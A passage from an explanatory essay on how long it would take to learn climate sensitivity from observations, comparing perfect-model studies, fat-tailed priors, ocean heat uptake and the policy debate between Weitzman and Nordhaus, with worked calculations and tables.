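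This suggests that Leach's thousands of years are the time needed to learn the two parameters separately, not the sensitivity itself. Kelly and Tan's description of the earlier work supports this reading. They say they follow both Kelly and Kolstad, and Leach, except that they study learning about the sensitivity itself instead of the basic parameters of the temperature equation. If that is right, the most pessimistic figure in this literature is less relevant to policy, because the sensitivity determines how much warming eventually occurs, while the division between persistence and yearly push mainly affects how soon it occurs.

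### When the ridge does hide the sensitivity

That reassurance depends on a climate that comes close to equilibrium within a few years, and the real one doesn't. The same equation can imitate a slower climate if b₁ is much closer to one. Let climate C have b₁ = 0.97 and b₂ = 0.09 °C, which gives a sensitivity of 3.0 °C, and climate D have b₁ = 0.98 and b₂ = 0.076 °C, which gives 3.8 °C. Start both from the pre-industrial state and raise carbon dioxide by 1% a year until it has doubled in year 70. Without noise, the warming in each is

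| | Climate C (ECS 3.0 °C) | Climate D (ECS 3.8 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| Year 35 | 0.59 °C | 0.55 °C |
| Year 70, when carbon dioxide has doubled | 1.78 °C | 1.79 °C |
| Year 140, after 70 more years at that level | 2.86 °C | 3.31 °C |

For the first 70 years the two temperatures are never more than about 0.04 °C apart, well below the noise in a single year, so the warming in year 70, which is the TCR, is nearly the same in both. An observer could learn the TCR quite well from this record and still have little idea whether the equilibrium sensitivity was 3.0 or 3.8 °C. The difference becomes clear only decades after carbon dioxide stops rising.

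Bauer and colleagues found the same pattern with a much more realistic model. It has a surface layer and a deep-ocean layer, and they treated every parameter as uncertain, including the forcing from carbon dioxide and the heat capacity of the deep ocean. Their artificial observer sees global temperature and ocean heat content from 2020 to 2050, in a world with a true ECS of 3 °C, a true TCR of 1.6 °C and mid-range emissions. Those observations narrow the 5–95% range by 65% for TCR but only 42% for ECS. They also reduce the width of the range for warming by 2100 from 1.6 °C to about 0.5 °C. The observer therefore learns fairly well how much the world will warm this century, while the final warming remains much more uncertain.

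These results partly count against Leach's and partly support them. Bauer and colleagues have many more than two unknowns, and their observer still makes real progress on ECS within thirty years, so a second unknown does not by itself turn decades into millennia. But a 42% narrower range is still far from a 5% margin, and when the true sensitivity was high, their observer had trouble separating feedback from forcing and overestimated both. Bauer and colleagues argue that earlier studies may have missed many such trade-offs by varying only a few parameters, and that including them could considerably change the estimated speed of learning.

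The main weakness of Leach's design is that his observer must estimate both parameters from a single series of global temperatures. Climate scientists can also use other evidence, such as measurements of how quickly heat enters the ocean, which bear directly on how long warmth persists. When two explanations fit one record equally well, finding a different kind of record is usually better than waiting for more of the same data.

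### Adding the ocean

Webster, Jakobovits and Norton tried this in 2008. In their perfect-model experiment they varied the size of the errors, the prior and the list of unknowns besides the sensitivity. (The other half of their study concerns how the speed of learning should affect near-term climate policy.)

An unknown rate of ocean heat uptake lengthened learning in their experiment, unless the observer could also use data such as sea level. The energy budget shows why. With heat uptake left open, the earlier rough calculation for 2019 becomes

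sensitivity = 3.93 × 1.29 / (2.72 − heat uptake)

With a heat uptake of 0.79 watts, this gives a sensitivity of 2.6 °C. If nobody had measured the heat uptake and any value from 0.5 to 1.1 watts seemed possible, the same surface warming would be compatible with sensitivities from 2.3 to 3.1 °C. Either the climate is less sensitive and most of the warming has already happened, or it is more sensitive and the ocean is delaying a larger share of the warming. A longer temperature record would eventually distinguish the two, but slowly, as with climates C and D.

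Sea level helps because water expands as it warms. An ocean that takes up 1.1 watts per square metre gains more than twice as much heat as one that takes up 0.5 watts, so it should expand roughly twice as much, even if the surface temperatures are identical. *Sensitivity of climate change projections to uncertainties* (Sokolov, Forest and Stone, 2010) used a climate model from MIT to compare the smallest and largest estimates of deep-ocean warming during the twentieth century. The choice of estimate greatly changed the projected sea level rise from thermal expansion. If heat uptake has a large effect on sea level, we can learn a good deal about heat uptake by measuring sea level.

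On the map, observations of sea level make the hill steeper in a different direction from observations of temperature, so the ridge gets shorter as well as thinner. A few decades of sea-level measurements can therefore be more informative than centuries of temperature measurements. But melting glaciers and ice sheets also raise the sea, so an observer has to subtract their contribution before using sea level to estimate the heat. Kelly and Tan, who discuss sea-level rise as a danger in its own right, point out that people would learn about future rise more slowly if ice sheets varied a lot for reasons unrelated to temperature.

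Webster, Jakobovits and Norton's result is limited because it covers only the unknowns they included. For instance, measuring heat uptake does little to reduce uncertainty about the forcing. Even with heat uptake fixed at 0.79 watts, the earlier calculation gave sensitivities from 1.9 to 4.3 °C across the assessed range for the net forcing, and sea level measurements would not narrow that spread.

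Hwang and colleagues raise an objection that applies to all three studies. Each gives the observer one observation per year and assumes that its precision never improves. But measurement errors in global temperature have fallen as countries have added weather stations and other instruments. The published waits are therefore somewhat too long, although better thermometers cannot remove natural variability or separate two parameters that produce the same temperatures.

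### Comparing the three answers

| Study | Unknown | Data | Criterion | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and Kolstad | One parameter, described later as either ocean heat capacity or forcing | Yearly temperature | Hypothesis tests | About 90 years |
| Leach | Persistence of temperature and its response to carbon | Yearly temperature | Rejecting values more than 5% from the truth, with 95% confidence | On the order of thousands of years |
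| Webster, Jakobovits and Norton | Sensitivity, with or without ocean heat uptake | Temperature, with or without sea level | Narrowing of the posterior for sensitivity | Longer if heat uptake is unknown, unless the observer also uses sea level |

The differences due to ocean heat uptake would remain even if all three studies had used the same criterion, because an ocean that warms slowly can mask a high sensitivity for decades. Any observer who doesn't know the rate of uptake will need either more time or more kinds of data. The general lesson of Leach's second unknown would also remain, at least in a climate that warms slowly.

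Much of the gap between 90 years and thousands of years, by contrast, is probably due to how learning is defined. The last three rows of the simplified calculation assume the same climate, noise, margin, confidence level and initial uncertainty, but learning the sensitivity takes 107 years and learning b₂ takes 5,200. Anyone who cites Leach's figure as the time needed to learn climate sensitivity should first check which of the two it refers to.

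## Why would a high sensitivity take longest to recognise?

Kelly and Tan's observer needs longer to learn a high sensitivity than a low one, and models with a more realistic ocean give the same result. This is unfortunate, because an early warning would be most useful if the sensitivity is high. There are two separate causes. First, under the formula that links feedback to warming, a small error in estimating a strong feedback becomes a large error in degrees of warming. Second, the deep ocean delays much of the warming that would reveal a high sensitivity.

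### A small error in a strong feedback

ECS is 1.2 °C divided by 1 − *f*, where *f* is the feedback parameter. Suppose scientists' estimate of *f* could be wrong by 0.05 in either direction.

| Estimate of *f* | ECS | ECS if *f* is 0.05 lower | ECS if *f* is 0.05 higher | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.0 °C | 1.8 °C | 2.2 °C | 0.3 °C |
| 0.60 | 3.0 °C | 2.7 °C | 3.4 °C | 0.8 °C |
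| 0.76 | 5.0 °C | 4.1 °C | 6.3 °C | 2.2 °C |

When *f* is high, 1 − *f* is small, so a change of 0.05 in *f* is a large fraction of it. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) defines the gain as ECS divided by 1.2 °C, and gives the error in the gain as roughly the error in *f* times the gain squared. At an ECS of 3.6 °C the gain is 3, so the error in the gain is about nine times the error in *f*.

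A symmetric bell curve for *f* therefore becomes a lopsided curve for ECS. Roe and Baker illustrate this with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, the same values that Kelly and Tan use for their prior. *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?* (Roe and Armour, 2011) calculates that these values imply a median ECS of 3.4 °C and a 5–95% range of 2.1 to 8.6 °C. The top of that range is four times as far from the median as the bottom is.

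Estimates from the temperature record are lopsided too, although *f* does not appear in them. In the rough calculation for 2019, the uncertain forcing is in the denominator, so lowering it changes the result much more than raising it by the same amount. Using observations available in 2011, Roe and Armour got a range of 1.5 to 12.1 °C. To make that range symmetric by improving the forcing estimate alone, scientists would have to shrink the estimate's error more than a hundredfold.

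Roe and Baker therefore argued that better knowledge of the feedbacks would hardly reduce the probability that ECS lies between 4.5 and 8 °C, somewhat above the usual range. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable*, replied that within the same framework, the uncertainty about ECS falls almost in proportion to the uncertainty about *f*. Putting numbers into Roe and Baker's formula, with the mean of *f* fixed at 0.65, shows that both statements can be true.

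| Standard deviation of *f* | Middle half of the distribution for ECS | Probability of 4.5–8 °C | Probability above 8 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.5–5.6 °C | 18% | 16% |
| 0.10 | 2.9–4.2 °C | 18% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 3.1–3.8 °C | 5% | almost 0% |

Halving the standard deviation of *f* from 0.20 to 0.10 more than halves the width of the middle range, as Hannart and colleagues would expect, and removes most of the extreme tail. But the probability of 4.5–8 °C stays at 18%, because as much probability moves into that range from above as moves out below it. Only the second halving, to 0.05, reduces it. So Roe and Baker's pessimism doesn't follow from the formula alone, but depends partly on a forecast that research will not get the standard deviation far below 0.10.

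### What the ocean holds back

High sensitivities are hard to tell apart from temperature measurements because the oceans adjust slowly, so the difference in warming takes centuries to appear in full. The shape of the formula would not cause this difficulty by itself. If the oceans adjusted at once, doubling carbon dioxide would cause 4.5 °C of warming under one sensitivity and 6 °C under another, and that difference would be as easy to detect as the difference between 1.5 and 3 °C.

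Climate scientists described this problem in the 1980s. Hansen, Russell and colleagues (1985) found in *Climate Response Times* that the time a climate takes to respond depends strongly on how much feedbacks amplify the warming and on how the ocean mixes heat downwards. Feedbacks act only on warming that has already happened, so a highly sensitive planet warms no faster than any other at first, but it warms more in total. They wrote that if ECS was 3 °C or more, most of the warming from gases already in the air had probably not yet occurred, which called a policy of "wait and see" into question. *Analytical solution for the effect of increasing CO2 on global mean temperature* (1985) showed that a century of observed warming was compatible with a wide range of sensitivities, partly because the delay in warming depends on the sensitivity.

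The two-layer model that Bauer and colleagues use makes the size of the effect easy to calculate. The surface layer, which includes the upper ocean, receives the forcing *F* and loses heat in two directions. For each degree that it has warmed, it radiates an extra λ watts per square metre to space. For each degree by which it has warmed more than the deep ocean, it passes γ watts downwards. Leaving out the noise,

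C₁ × (rate of surface warming) = *F* − λT₁ − γ(T₁ − T₂)

C₂ × (rate of deep-ocean warming) = γ(T₁ − T₂)

T₁ and T₂ are the warming of the two layers, and C₁ and C₂ are their heat capacities. A strong amplifying feedback (a high *f*) means a low λ, because the planet then sheds little extra heat per degree of warming. The deep layer has about twelve times the heat capacity of the surface layer, so the model has a fast response that takes about 10 years and a slow one that takes about 200.

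Bauer and colleagues derive the ratio of slow to fast warming from two snapshots. In the first decades the deep ocean has barely warmed, so T₂ is close to zero. The surface then settles roughly where *F* = λT₁ + γT₁, which gives

fast warming ≈ *F* / (λ + γ)

If *F* is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, this is approximately the TCR. After many centuries the layers have warmed equally and no heat flows down, so *F* = λT₁ and the total warming is *F*/λ, which is the ECS. The slow warming is the difference between the two:

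slow warming ≈ *F*/λ − *F*/(λ + γ) = γ*F* / (λ(λ + γ))

The ratio of slow warming to fast warming is γ/λ. As λ falls, both ECS and the share of the warming that arrives late increase.

*The Shape of Things to Come* (Baker and Roe, 2009) describes ocean heat uptake as a temporary negative feedback. While the deep ocean is still cold, the uptake term γ adds to the feedback parameter λ, and the planet behaves as if it were less sensitive than it is. This matters little if λ is large, but if λ is small, meaning sensitivity is high, γ makes up much of the sum λ + γ. The surface temperature then gives less information about λ, which the observer needs to know.

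In the full model, the surface loses about 1.58 watts for every watt that the deep ocean gains, and the difference goes to space. This roughly represents feedbacks that change as the warming spreads. Multiplying γ by 1.58 in the formula and using the study's central values (γ = 0.70, λ = 1.258 and a forcing of about 3.77 watts) gives an ECS of 3.0 °C and a TCR of 1.6 °C, the same values that Bauer and colleagues take as the truth in their main experiment. The table changes only λ from these values.

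| ECS | λ | Fast warming | Slow warming | Slow share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 2.51 | 1.04 °C | 0.46 °C | 31% |
| 3.0 °C | 1.26 | 1.59 °C | 1.41 °C | 47% |
| 4.5 °C | 0.84 | 1.94 °C | 2.56 °C | 57% |
| 6.0 °C | 0.63 | 2.17 °C | 3.83 °C | 64% |

In the simulations, the slow share of warming rises from about 42% for a low ECS to about 56% for a high one. Each row of the table adds 1.5 °C to ECS, but the fast warming grows by only 0.55 °C, then 0.35 °C, then 0.23 °C. The evidence in a year of data depends on the square of the difference in fast warming, so telling 4.5 from 6 °C takes five to six times as much data as telling 1.5 from 3 °C.

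In *Historical and future learning about climate sensitivity*, Urban, Holden and colleagues (2014) estimated dates for these comparisons. They ran perfect-model experiments with a simple model of the Earth's energy balance, in which the observer has data on global temperature and ocean heat uptake.

- An observer can distinguish 1.5 °C from 3 °C by 2030.
- Distinguishing 3 °C from 4.5 °C takes until 2040.
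- Distinguishing 4.5 °C from 6 °C takes until 2065.

Counting from publication, the waits are 16, 26 and 51 years. Urban and colleagues attribute the longest wait to the ocean's slower response when sensitivity is high. These tests are much easier than Kelly and Tan's because 4.5 °C is 50% above 3 °C, while Kelly and Tan's test uses a 5% difference, so the dates do not mean that the sensitivity would be known precisely by 2065. The experiments are optimistic in assuming that heat data cover the whole ocean, but pessimistic in using only simple global averages and simple physics.

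### Learning from artificial data up to 2100

Bauer and colleagues asked the harder question of how wide the whole distribution would still be. They used an ensemble of 500 members and artificial observations that start in 2020. Each member starts with parameters drawn at random from the prior. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to find the best compromise between staying near that draw and matching the artificial temperatures and ocean heat. The spread of the 500 adjusted members is the posterior. The observer does not know in advance which part of the record is noise, so the algorithm also has to estimate the internal variability, which carries over slightly from year to year.

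If the true ECS is 3 °C, the ranges in 2050 are the ones given earlier, 42% narrower for ECS and 65% narrower for TCR. The central estimates are close to the true values, at 2.86 °C for ECS and 1.56 °C for TCR.

The researchers then changed the true value by altering λ. This made little difference to how well the observer could estimate TCR. The TCR range in 2050 was between 33% and 44% of its original width in every case, and by 2100 the central estimate was never more than 1.5% off. But the ECS range in 2050 was between 40% and 109% of its original width, so in the worst case thirty years of new data left the observer slightly less certain. The range narrowed less when the true value was high.

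If the true ECS is low, an observer in 2100 has a range 1.16 °C wide and a central estimate within 7% of the truth. If the true ECS is about 5 °C, the range is still 2.9 °C wide and the central estimate is off by 16%. The prior for λ alone corresponds to sensitivities from about 2 to 6 °C, so most of the initial uncertainty would remain after eighty years of measurements. Because the prior is centred on 3 °C, the central estimate is presumably too low, so people would tend to underestimate the sensitivity in the more dangerous world.

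A climate sensitivity of 5 °C is at the edge of what scientists consider plausible. The World Climate Research Programme's 2020 assessment gave a 5–95% range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C, as summarised in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*. But that assessment combined the temperature record with evidence about individual feedbacks and past climates, whereas the observer in these experiments starts with a wide prior and adds only new measurements of temperature and ocean heat.

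The split into fast and slow warming explains the results well. The fast mode produces most of the warming for the first eighty years, whatever the true ECS is. Thirty years of data therefore greatly reduce the uncertainty about fast warming but barely reduce the uncertainty about slow warming. When ECS is high, the uncertainty about slow warming even grows a little. Resolving it would take observations from hundreds of years in the future, when the climate approaches equilibrium. High values are also harder to recognise because feedback and forcing trade off against each other when both are unknown.

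### What perfect-model experiments leave out

In Bauer and colleagues' experiments, λ is constant in both the artificial climate and the model that the observer fits to it. The real λ depends on where the warming happens. *Energy budget diagnosis of changing climate feedback* explains the most important case. Air rises over the western tropical Pacific, and warming there makes the lower atmosphere more stable over distant parts of the tropics. More low cloud forms over those distant areas and reflects sunlight, so the planet sheds more heat for each degree of global warming than it would if the same warming happened elsewhere. Climate scientists call this the pattern effect. It has made the climate look less sensitive in recent decades because warming was concentrated in the western Pacific.

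*Recent Weakening of the Global Radiative Feedback* (Van Loon, Rugenstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much λ has varied. It uses a neural network, trained on climate simulations, to predict from a map of surface temperatures how much heat the planet radiates, and applies it to reconstructions of observed temperatures up to 2025. Over moving 30-year windows, λ was about 1 watt per square metre per degree in the early to mid twentieth century, about 3 around the mid-1990s and about 2 most recently. Dividing the 3.93 watts per square metre from a doubling of carbon dioxide by these values gives an ECS of 3.9 °C, then 1.3 °C, then 2.0 °C. An observer who took each value of λ as permanent would have made these three estimates even if the true sensitivity to carbon dioxide had stayed the same.

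Even the present value of λ is uncertain. A separate estimate from satellite data also shows that λ has fallen since the 1990s, but puts it at 1 or less for 1995–2024, which would imply an ECS of at least 3.9 °C instead of 2.0 °C. Van Loon and colleagues suspect that the forcing estimate behind the satellite figure rises too slowly. If so, the two estimates differ, again, because forcing is hard to separate from feedback.

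Using a better model in the experiment helps only partly. Gregory, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *How accurately can the climate sensitivity to CO2 be estimated from historical climate change?*, ran a perfect-model test with full climate models, in which patterns of warming can change. One of the models supplied 100 simulated histories that differed only in their internal variability. Besides adding scatter, that variability made the estimates about 10% too high when calculated over the whole period since about 1860, and 20% too high when calculated over 30 years. Uncertainty about past forcing added an error of 30–45%. The inferred sensitivity also varied by a factor of two over the decades, partly because the climate responds differently to volcanic eruptions than to carbon dioxide.

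More worryingly, the most recent decades gave the highest inferred sensitivity in the simulations, close to the models' true average of 3.6 °C, but the lowest in the real record, 1.6 °C for 1985–2011. Anyone who used the simulations to choose the best decades for measuring sensitivity would have chosen the most misleading part of the real record. Gregory and colleagues conclude that the real record over the whole historical period understates the sensitivity to carbon dioxide by 30%. They are more hopeful about the first thirty years of this century, provided that no large volcano erupts.

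Bauer and colleagues expect changing feedbacks to make learning slower than in their experiments, because shifting patterns of warming would obscure the underlying sensitivity while the climate adjusts. This seems right, since every year of data is evidence about the same number only if λ is constant. If λ drifts, forty years of strong heat loss could mean either that the sensitivity is low or that warming has so far happened in places where it causes the most heat loss, and a longer record of the global average would not distinguish between the two. Their factor of 1.58 represents only part of this. Their model also cannot represent new processes, such as faster thawing of permafrost. They still expect their main finding, that TCR is easier to learn than ECS, to hold in a model with changing feedbacks.

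But TCR estimates also have problems. *Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming* warns that the observed warming trend includes decades-long swings in Pacific climate, which can bias projections based on that trend. Errors as small as those in the perfect-model experiment (under 1.5%) are therefore unlikely in practice.

### Which sensitivity do this century's decisions need?

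The transient climate response (TCR) is a much better guide than equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) to the warming that sea walls, crops and heat plans will have to cope with in 2070. In the table above, worlds with an ECS of 3 °C and 6 °C differ by only about 0.6 °C in the fast warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Frey and colleagues (2017) found something similar in a much more detailed model when they changed how clouds outside the tropics respond to warming. The change raised the model's ECS by 1.5 °C but hardly affected its warming in the twenty-first century, because the ocean took up the additional heat and carried it to depth. Bauer and colleagues add that the remaining carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before passing a given temperature, also depends on the transient response.

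Roe and Armour point out that ECS describes a hypothetical temperature rise that might take thousands of years to complete, and that very high warming, if it happens, would come only on the longest timescales. They think arguments about the exact shape of the distribution matter little compared with the damage climate change could do this century.

That goes a bit too far, because some decisions made this century, such as the concentration at which to stabilise carbon dioxide, have consequences that last much longer. If people held it at twice the pre-industrial level, worlds with an ECS of 3 °C and 6 °C would look fairly similar at first, with 1.6 and 2.2 °C of fast warming. Another 1.4 °C would then follow in the first world and 3.8 °C in the second. The people choosing the concentration could have learned very little from a good estimate of TCR about which world they lived in.

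## Can the worst cases be ruled out before the exact value is known?

Someone choosing a level for carbon dioxide would benefit a lot from knowing that climate sensitivity isn't 6 °C, even without knowing its exact value. In Kelly and Tan's model, if the true sensitivity is moderate, the planner can reject very high values in less than a decade, whereas full learning takes about 80 years on average. They call the early milestone partial learning, but tail rejection is a more exact name, since the value itself may still be quite uncertain.

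### Where the fat tail comes from

Kelly and Tan's planner starts with a bell curve for b₁, the fraction of warmth carried over each year. The sensitivity becomes infinite at b₁ = 1, where the bell curve is still slightly above zero. As b₁ approaches 1, halving the remaining distance doubles the sensitivity. At very high sensitivities, doubling the sensitivity therefore only halves the probability of exceeding it.

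The prior has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. It gives a 2.2% chance of a sensitivity above 10 °C and a 0.7% chance of one above 20 °C. A bell curve for the sensitivity itself, centred on 2.76 °C and with the same probability above 4.26 °C, would give about a two-in-a-million chance of exceeding 10 °C. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, note that the prior distribution has infinite variance. Its mean is also infinite without a cap. Kelly and Tan cap temperature at 26.8 °C in their calculations, and their "mean" sensitivity is the value that corresponds to the mean of b₁.

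### Seven years or fifty-seven

The tail has no agreed starting point. Kelly and Tan put it 1.5 °C above the planner's current mean estimate, which is initially 4.26 °C. About a sixth of the prior lies in this tail. Because wrongly dismissing a high sensitivity could be very costly, they require 99% or 99.9% confidence to rule it out, compared with 95% for full learning.

The earlier hand calculation needs only new numbers. It again assumes a constant 1 °C of warming and an estimate that happens to equal the truth. A sensitivity of 4.26 °C corresponds to a b₁ of 0.773, which is 0.123 above the true 0.65. Rejecting it at the 0.1% level means that this gap must be at least 3.09 posterior standard deviations, so the required precision is (3.09/0.123)², or about 628. The prior supplies 59 and each year adds 82.6:

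- truth 2.76 °C, rejecting 4.26 °C or more: (628 − 59) / 82.6 = 6.9 years

If the true sensitivity is 5 °C, the tail starts at 6.5 °C. The corresponding values of b₁ are 0.807 and 0.851, only 0.045 apart, and the required precision rises to about 4,805:

- truth 5 °C, rejecting 6.5 °C or more: (4,805 − 59) / 82.6 = 57 years

At the 1% level the waits are 3.6 and 32 years.

The first wait is so short because the gap is more than seven times as wide as in full learning, where the observer had to reject a value only 0.0167 away. The wider gap cuts the required precision by a factor of about 55, while the stricter confidence level raises it by a factor of only 3.5. The observer can also learn that disasters are unlikely without witnessing one, because each ordinary year near the moderate forecast is evidence against the high values. Kelly and Tan present this as a surprise, because the common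 intuition was that learning about rare catastrophes must be slow.

Because the tail's border moves with the true sensitivity, rejecting the tail isn't always good news. In a 5 °C world, it means the planner has learned that the sensitivity is about 5 °C and can exclude something even worse. Kelly and Tan considered a fixed border, but a true value just below it would take practically forever to distinguish from the tail. Evidence that the sensitivity is high arrives much sooner than an upper limit on it. In the same hand calculation, an observer in a 5 °C world needs between five and six years to reject 2.76 °C and everything below it at the 0.1% level.

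In Kelly and Tan's simulations, rejecting the tail takes 7.2 years if the true sensitivity is 2.76 °C and 16.1 years if it is 5 °C. The first figure agrees with the hand calculation. The second is far below 57 years because a world with a sensitivity of 5 °C warms very quickly in their equation, which makes each year more informative. Even with greenhouse gases frozen at their 2005 level, warming in the equation rises from 0.73 °C in 2005 to 2.0 °C in 2015 for such a world.

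Kelly and Tan's quick detection of a high sensitivity relies on a burst of early warming that the deep ocean would mostly suppress on a real planet with an ocean like ours. If their equation were right, temperatures since 2005 would have ruled out a sensitivity of 5 °C long ago, but the 2021 assessment still had that value at the edge of its range.

### Which average?

Kelly and Tan's 2013 working paper gives inconsistent figures for the average wait over all possible sensitivities. The introduction gives about 17 years at the 0.1% level, but the table of results gives 14.6 years, and 9.0 years at the 1% level. The only entry near 17 is for a variant that adds an ocean layer and counts the first rejection even if it does not last. The abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management* in 2015 repeats the main conclusion but gives no learning times.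 The figures below are from the working paper's table, which is probably more reliable than its introduction.

| Average wait | Tail rejection, 99% confidence | Tail rejection, 99.9% confidence | Full learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 9.0 years | 14.6 years | 85.4 years |
| With an ocean layer | 15.8 years | 24.4 years | 110.5 years |

Conte and Kelly, one of whom co-wrote the paper, summarised the journal version in 2021 and wrote that learning flattens the tail considerably "in the first few decades". That sounds slower than nine to fifteen years.

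All these averages are short partly because they give little weight to the slow cases. Tail rejection takes less than ten years for true values near 2.76 °C, but 90 years or more for the highest values that Kelly and Tan plot, and the prior puts only about 11% on sensitivities above 5 °C. An average over the prior is a fair estimate of how long we should expect to wait, but it understates the wait if sensitivity is above 5 °C, and that possibility is the reason for taking precautions.

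### What the planner does with the knowledge

To measure the effect on policy, Kelly and Tan compare three planners with the same best guess for climate sensitivity, 2.76 °C. The first is certain of that value, the second is uncertain and expects to learn, and the third is uncertain and never learns.

| Planner | Initial emissions, compared with certainty | Initial carbon tax |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | – | $37 a ton |
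| Uncertain, will learn | 19% lower | $46 a ton |
| Uncertain, will not learn | 38% lower | $60 a ton |

The additional cuts insure against a high sensitivity, and the prospect of learning halves them because a planner who can change course later needs to cut less now. As the evidence comes in, the learner's emissions approach those of the planner who was certain all along, and after 16 years they are about 1% lower. By 2015 in the simulations, the planner has rejected the tail, but the 95% interval for the sensitivity still runs from 2.4 to 3.3 °C. Kelly and Tan conclude that this remaining uncertainty hardly matters for policy.

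In the simulations where the true climate sensitivity is 5 °C, the learner begins with the same modest cuts, learns that they were too small, and comes within about 1% of the right emissions after 17 years. It then emits slightly less than the fully informed planner for a long time to make up for the early excess.

How much learning reduces the insurance depends on how much the planner cares about the future. When Kelly and Tan discounted future welfare at 3% a year instead of 5%, the insurance rose to 36% with learning and 47% without. Learning then reduced the insurance by only about a quarter instead of half, because large emissions cuts were worthwhile for most of the values the planner might discover.

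Hwang (2014), in *Fat-tailed uncertainty and the learning-effect*, describes another way in which learning weakens the case for cuts. Warming provides information about climate sensitivity, so cutting emissions slows learning. This weakens the case more when the tail is fatter and learning is faster. The logic is sound, but a stricter climate policy barely slows learning in Kelly and Tan's model, so most of the halving must come from the freedom to adjust policy later.

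### How much rests on the equation

The seven-year estimate assumes an observer who knows everything about the climate except b₁. Kelly and Tan acknowledge that several simultaneous unknowns would slow learning, and that they cannot say how much learning about the tail would slow.

Suppose the observer has the forcing wrong. The planet has warmed by 1 °C, and the observer believes greenhouse gases are adding 0.35 °C a year, but unnoticed aerosols have reduced the true figure to 0.23 °C. The observer then attributes too much of the warming to the forcing and too little to feedback. The estimate of b₁ settles at 0.65, which implies a sensitivity of 2.76 °C, although the true value is 4.26 °C. After seven years, the observer rejects the true value with 99.9% confidence.

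The rough energy-budget calculation for 2019 shows how close the real uncertainty comes to this. Reaching a sensitivity of 4.26 °C in that formula takes a net forcing of 1.98 watts per square metre. So an observer who wants to exclude the tail at the 0.1% level has to be 99.9% sure that the forcing was higher than that, and the assessed 90% range starts at 1.96. That is good enough to reject the tail at about the 5% level and nowhere near good enough for 0.1%. More years of temperature readings average out the weather, but they do not average out a mistake about aerosols. (The calculation also leaves out the pattern effect, which makes high values harder still to exclude.)

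The noise matters less. If half of each year's shock carried over into the next, the wait would rise from 7 to about 21 years with moderate sensitivity, and from 57 to about 172 years with high sensitivity. With Jensen and Traeger's larger estimate of the noise, the waits would be 24 and 199 years. These are big increases for high sensitivity, but ruling out the worst cases would still take decades at most if sensitivity is moderate.

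Doubt about the equation limits how far the temperature record can lower the probability of the tail. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that the equation is wrong in a way that makes the record useless as evidence about the tail. If it is wrong in that way, the probability of the tail stays where it began, at about 16.5%. However long the record gets, the overall probability of the tail therefore cannot drop below 5% of 16.5%, or about 0.8%. To get down to 0.1%, the observer would have to be at least 99.4% sure of the equation beforehand, which seems hard to justify for a one-line model of the climate.

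The ocean layer in Kelly and Tan's second test only partly resolves this. They argue that a slow ocean barely affects learning because its temperature hardly changes from one year to the next. That is true if the observer knows how fast heat flows into the ocean and can subtract it, as the observer in their test does. An observer who also has to learn the heat flow faces the problem shown by climates C and D above, which looked the same for seventy years but ended 0.8 °C apart.

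### A slower learner

Hwang, Reynès and Tol (2017), in *The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, built a similar model, in which a planner with a fat-tailed belief about climate sensitivity updates it from each year's temperature. Like Kelly and Tan, they find that a planner who can learn makes smaller emissions cuts than one who cannot. The larger the effect of the fat tail on policy, the more learning offsets it. Learning also makes the best carbon tax depend less on the true sensitivity. A planner who starts with a wrong belief has fewer regrets if they can learn.

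The two models differ in how quickly learning happens. Hwang, Reynès and Tol describe learning as relatively slow, with the uncertainty only partly resolved over time. Conte and Kelly attribute the difference to the feedbacks that remain uncertain, which affect temperature more gradually in the model with slower learning.

Hwang, Tol and Hofkes use a closely related model whose prior has the same mean and standard deviation as Kelly and Tan's. They apply these numbers to the physical feedback *f*, whereas Kelly and Tan apply them directly to the fraction of warmth carried over each year. A change in *f* affects next year's temperature only as fast as the surface responds to extra energy, so a single reading is less informative, as in Jensen and Traeger's model. The real surface responds slowly, so Hwang, Tol and Hofkes's model is more believable than Kelly and Tan's on this point.

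### Would a correction come in time?

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the probability distribution for climate sensitivity keeps a fat tail even after Bayesian learning. He derived from this his "dismal theorem" that if people are sufficiently averse to risk, the expected loss from a climate catastrophe has no upper limit, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down.

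Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem needs extreme assumptions, including that zero consumption is infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of an impact. He also thought that evidence from past climates sets a secure, though rather high, upper limit on climate sensitivity.

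Kelly and Tan's result is consistent with the mathematics on both sides. Their tail stays fat forever, but by the time the planner has rejected 4.26 °C in the worked example, the standard deviation of b₁ has fallen from 0.13 to 0.04, and the probability in the far tail has shrunk by a factor of more than a hundred trillion. Once temperature has a ceiling, policy depends on how much probability is in the tail and hardly at all on the tail's shape. Within the model, this is a good answer to Weitzman, but it is a weaker answer to his broader worry about what the models leave out.

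The practical dispute is over timing. According to Conte and Kelly, Nordhaus (2011) argued in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* for a mid-course correction once temperatures escalate. Weitzman (2009) had already asked in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* whether anyone could learn about a high sensitivity fast enough for such corrections to be realistic. He also worried that warming might release carbon from permafrost and the seabed. When he included such releases, calculations he called extraordinarily crude gave about a 5% chance that the equivalent of a doubling of CO2 would eventually bring more than 10 °C of warming.

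Kelly and Tan agree with Nordhaus, and their argument is plausible for feedbacks that act quickly, because rapid warming can be detected early. Conte and Kelly argue that slow feedbacks also leave time for corrections, since the damage comes later. This is only partly convincing, because the emissions that commit the planet to late warming happen much earlier, and in Kelly and Tan's model the excess greenhouse gas disappears at less than 1% a year. Kelly and Tan add that a change of regime in the far future might be hard to learn about today unless the process behind it is already observable. Their planner could miss the effect of carbon that is still frozen in the ground, for example.

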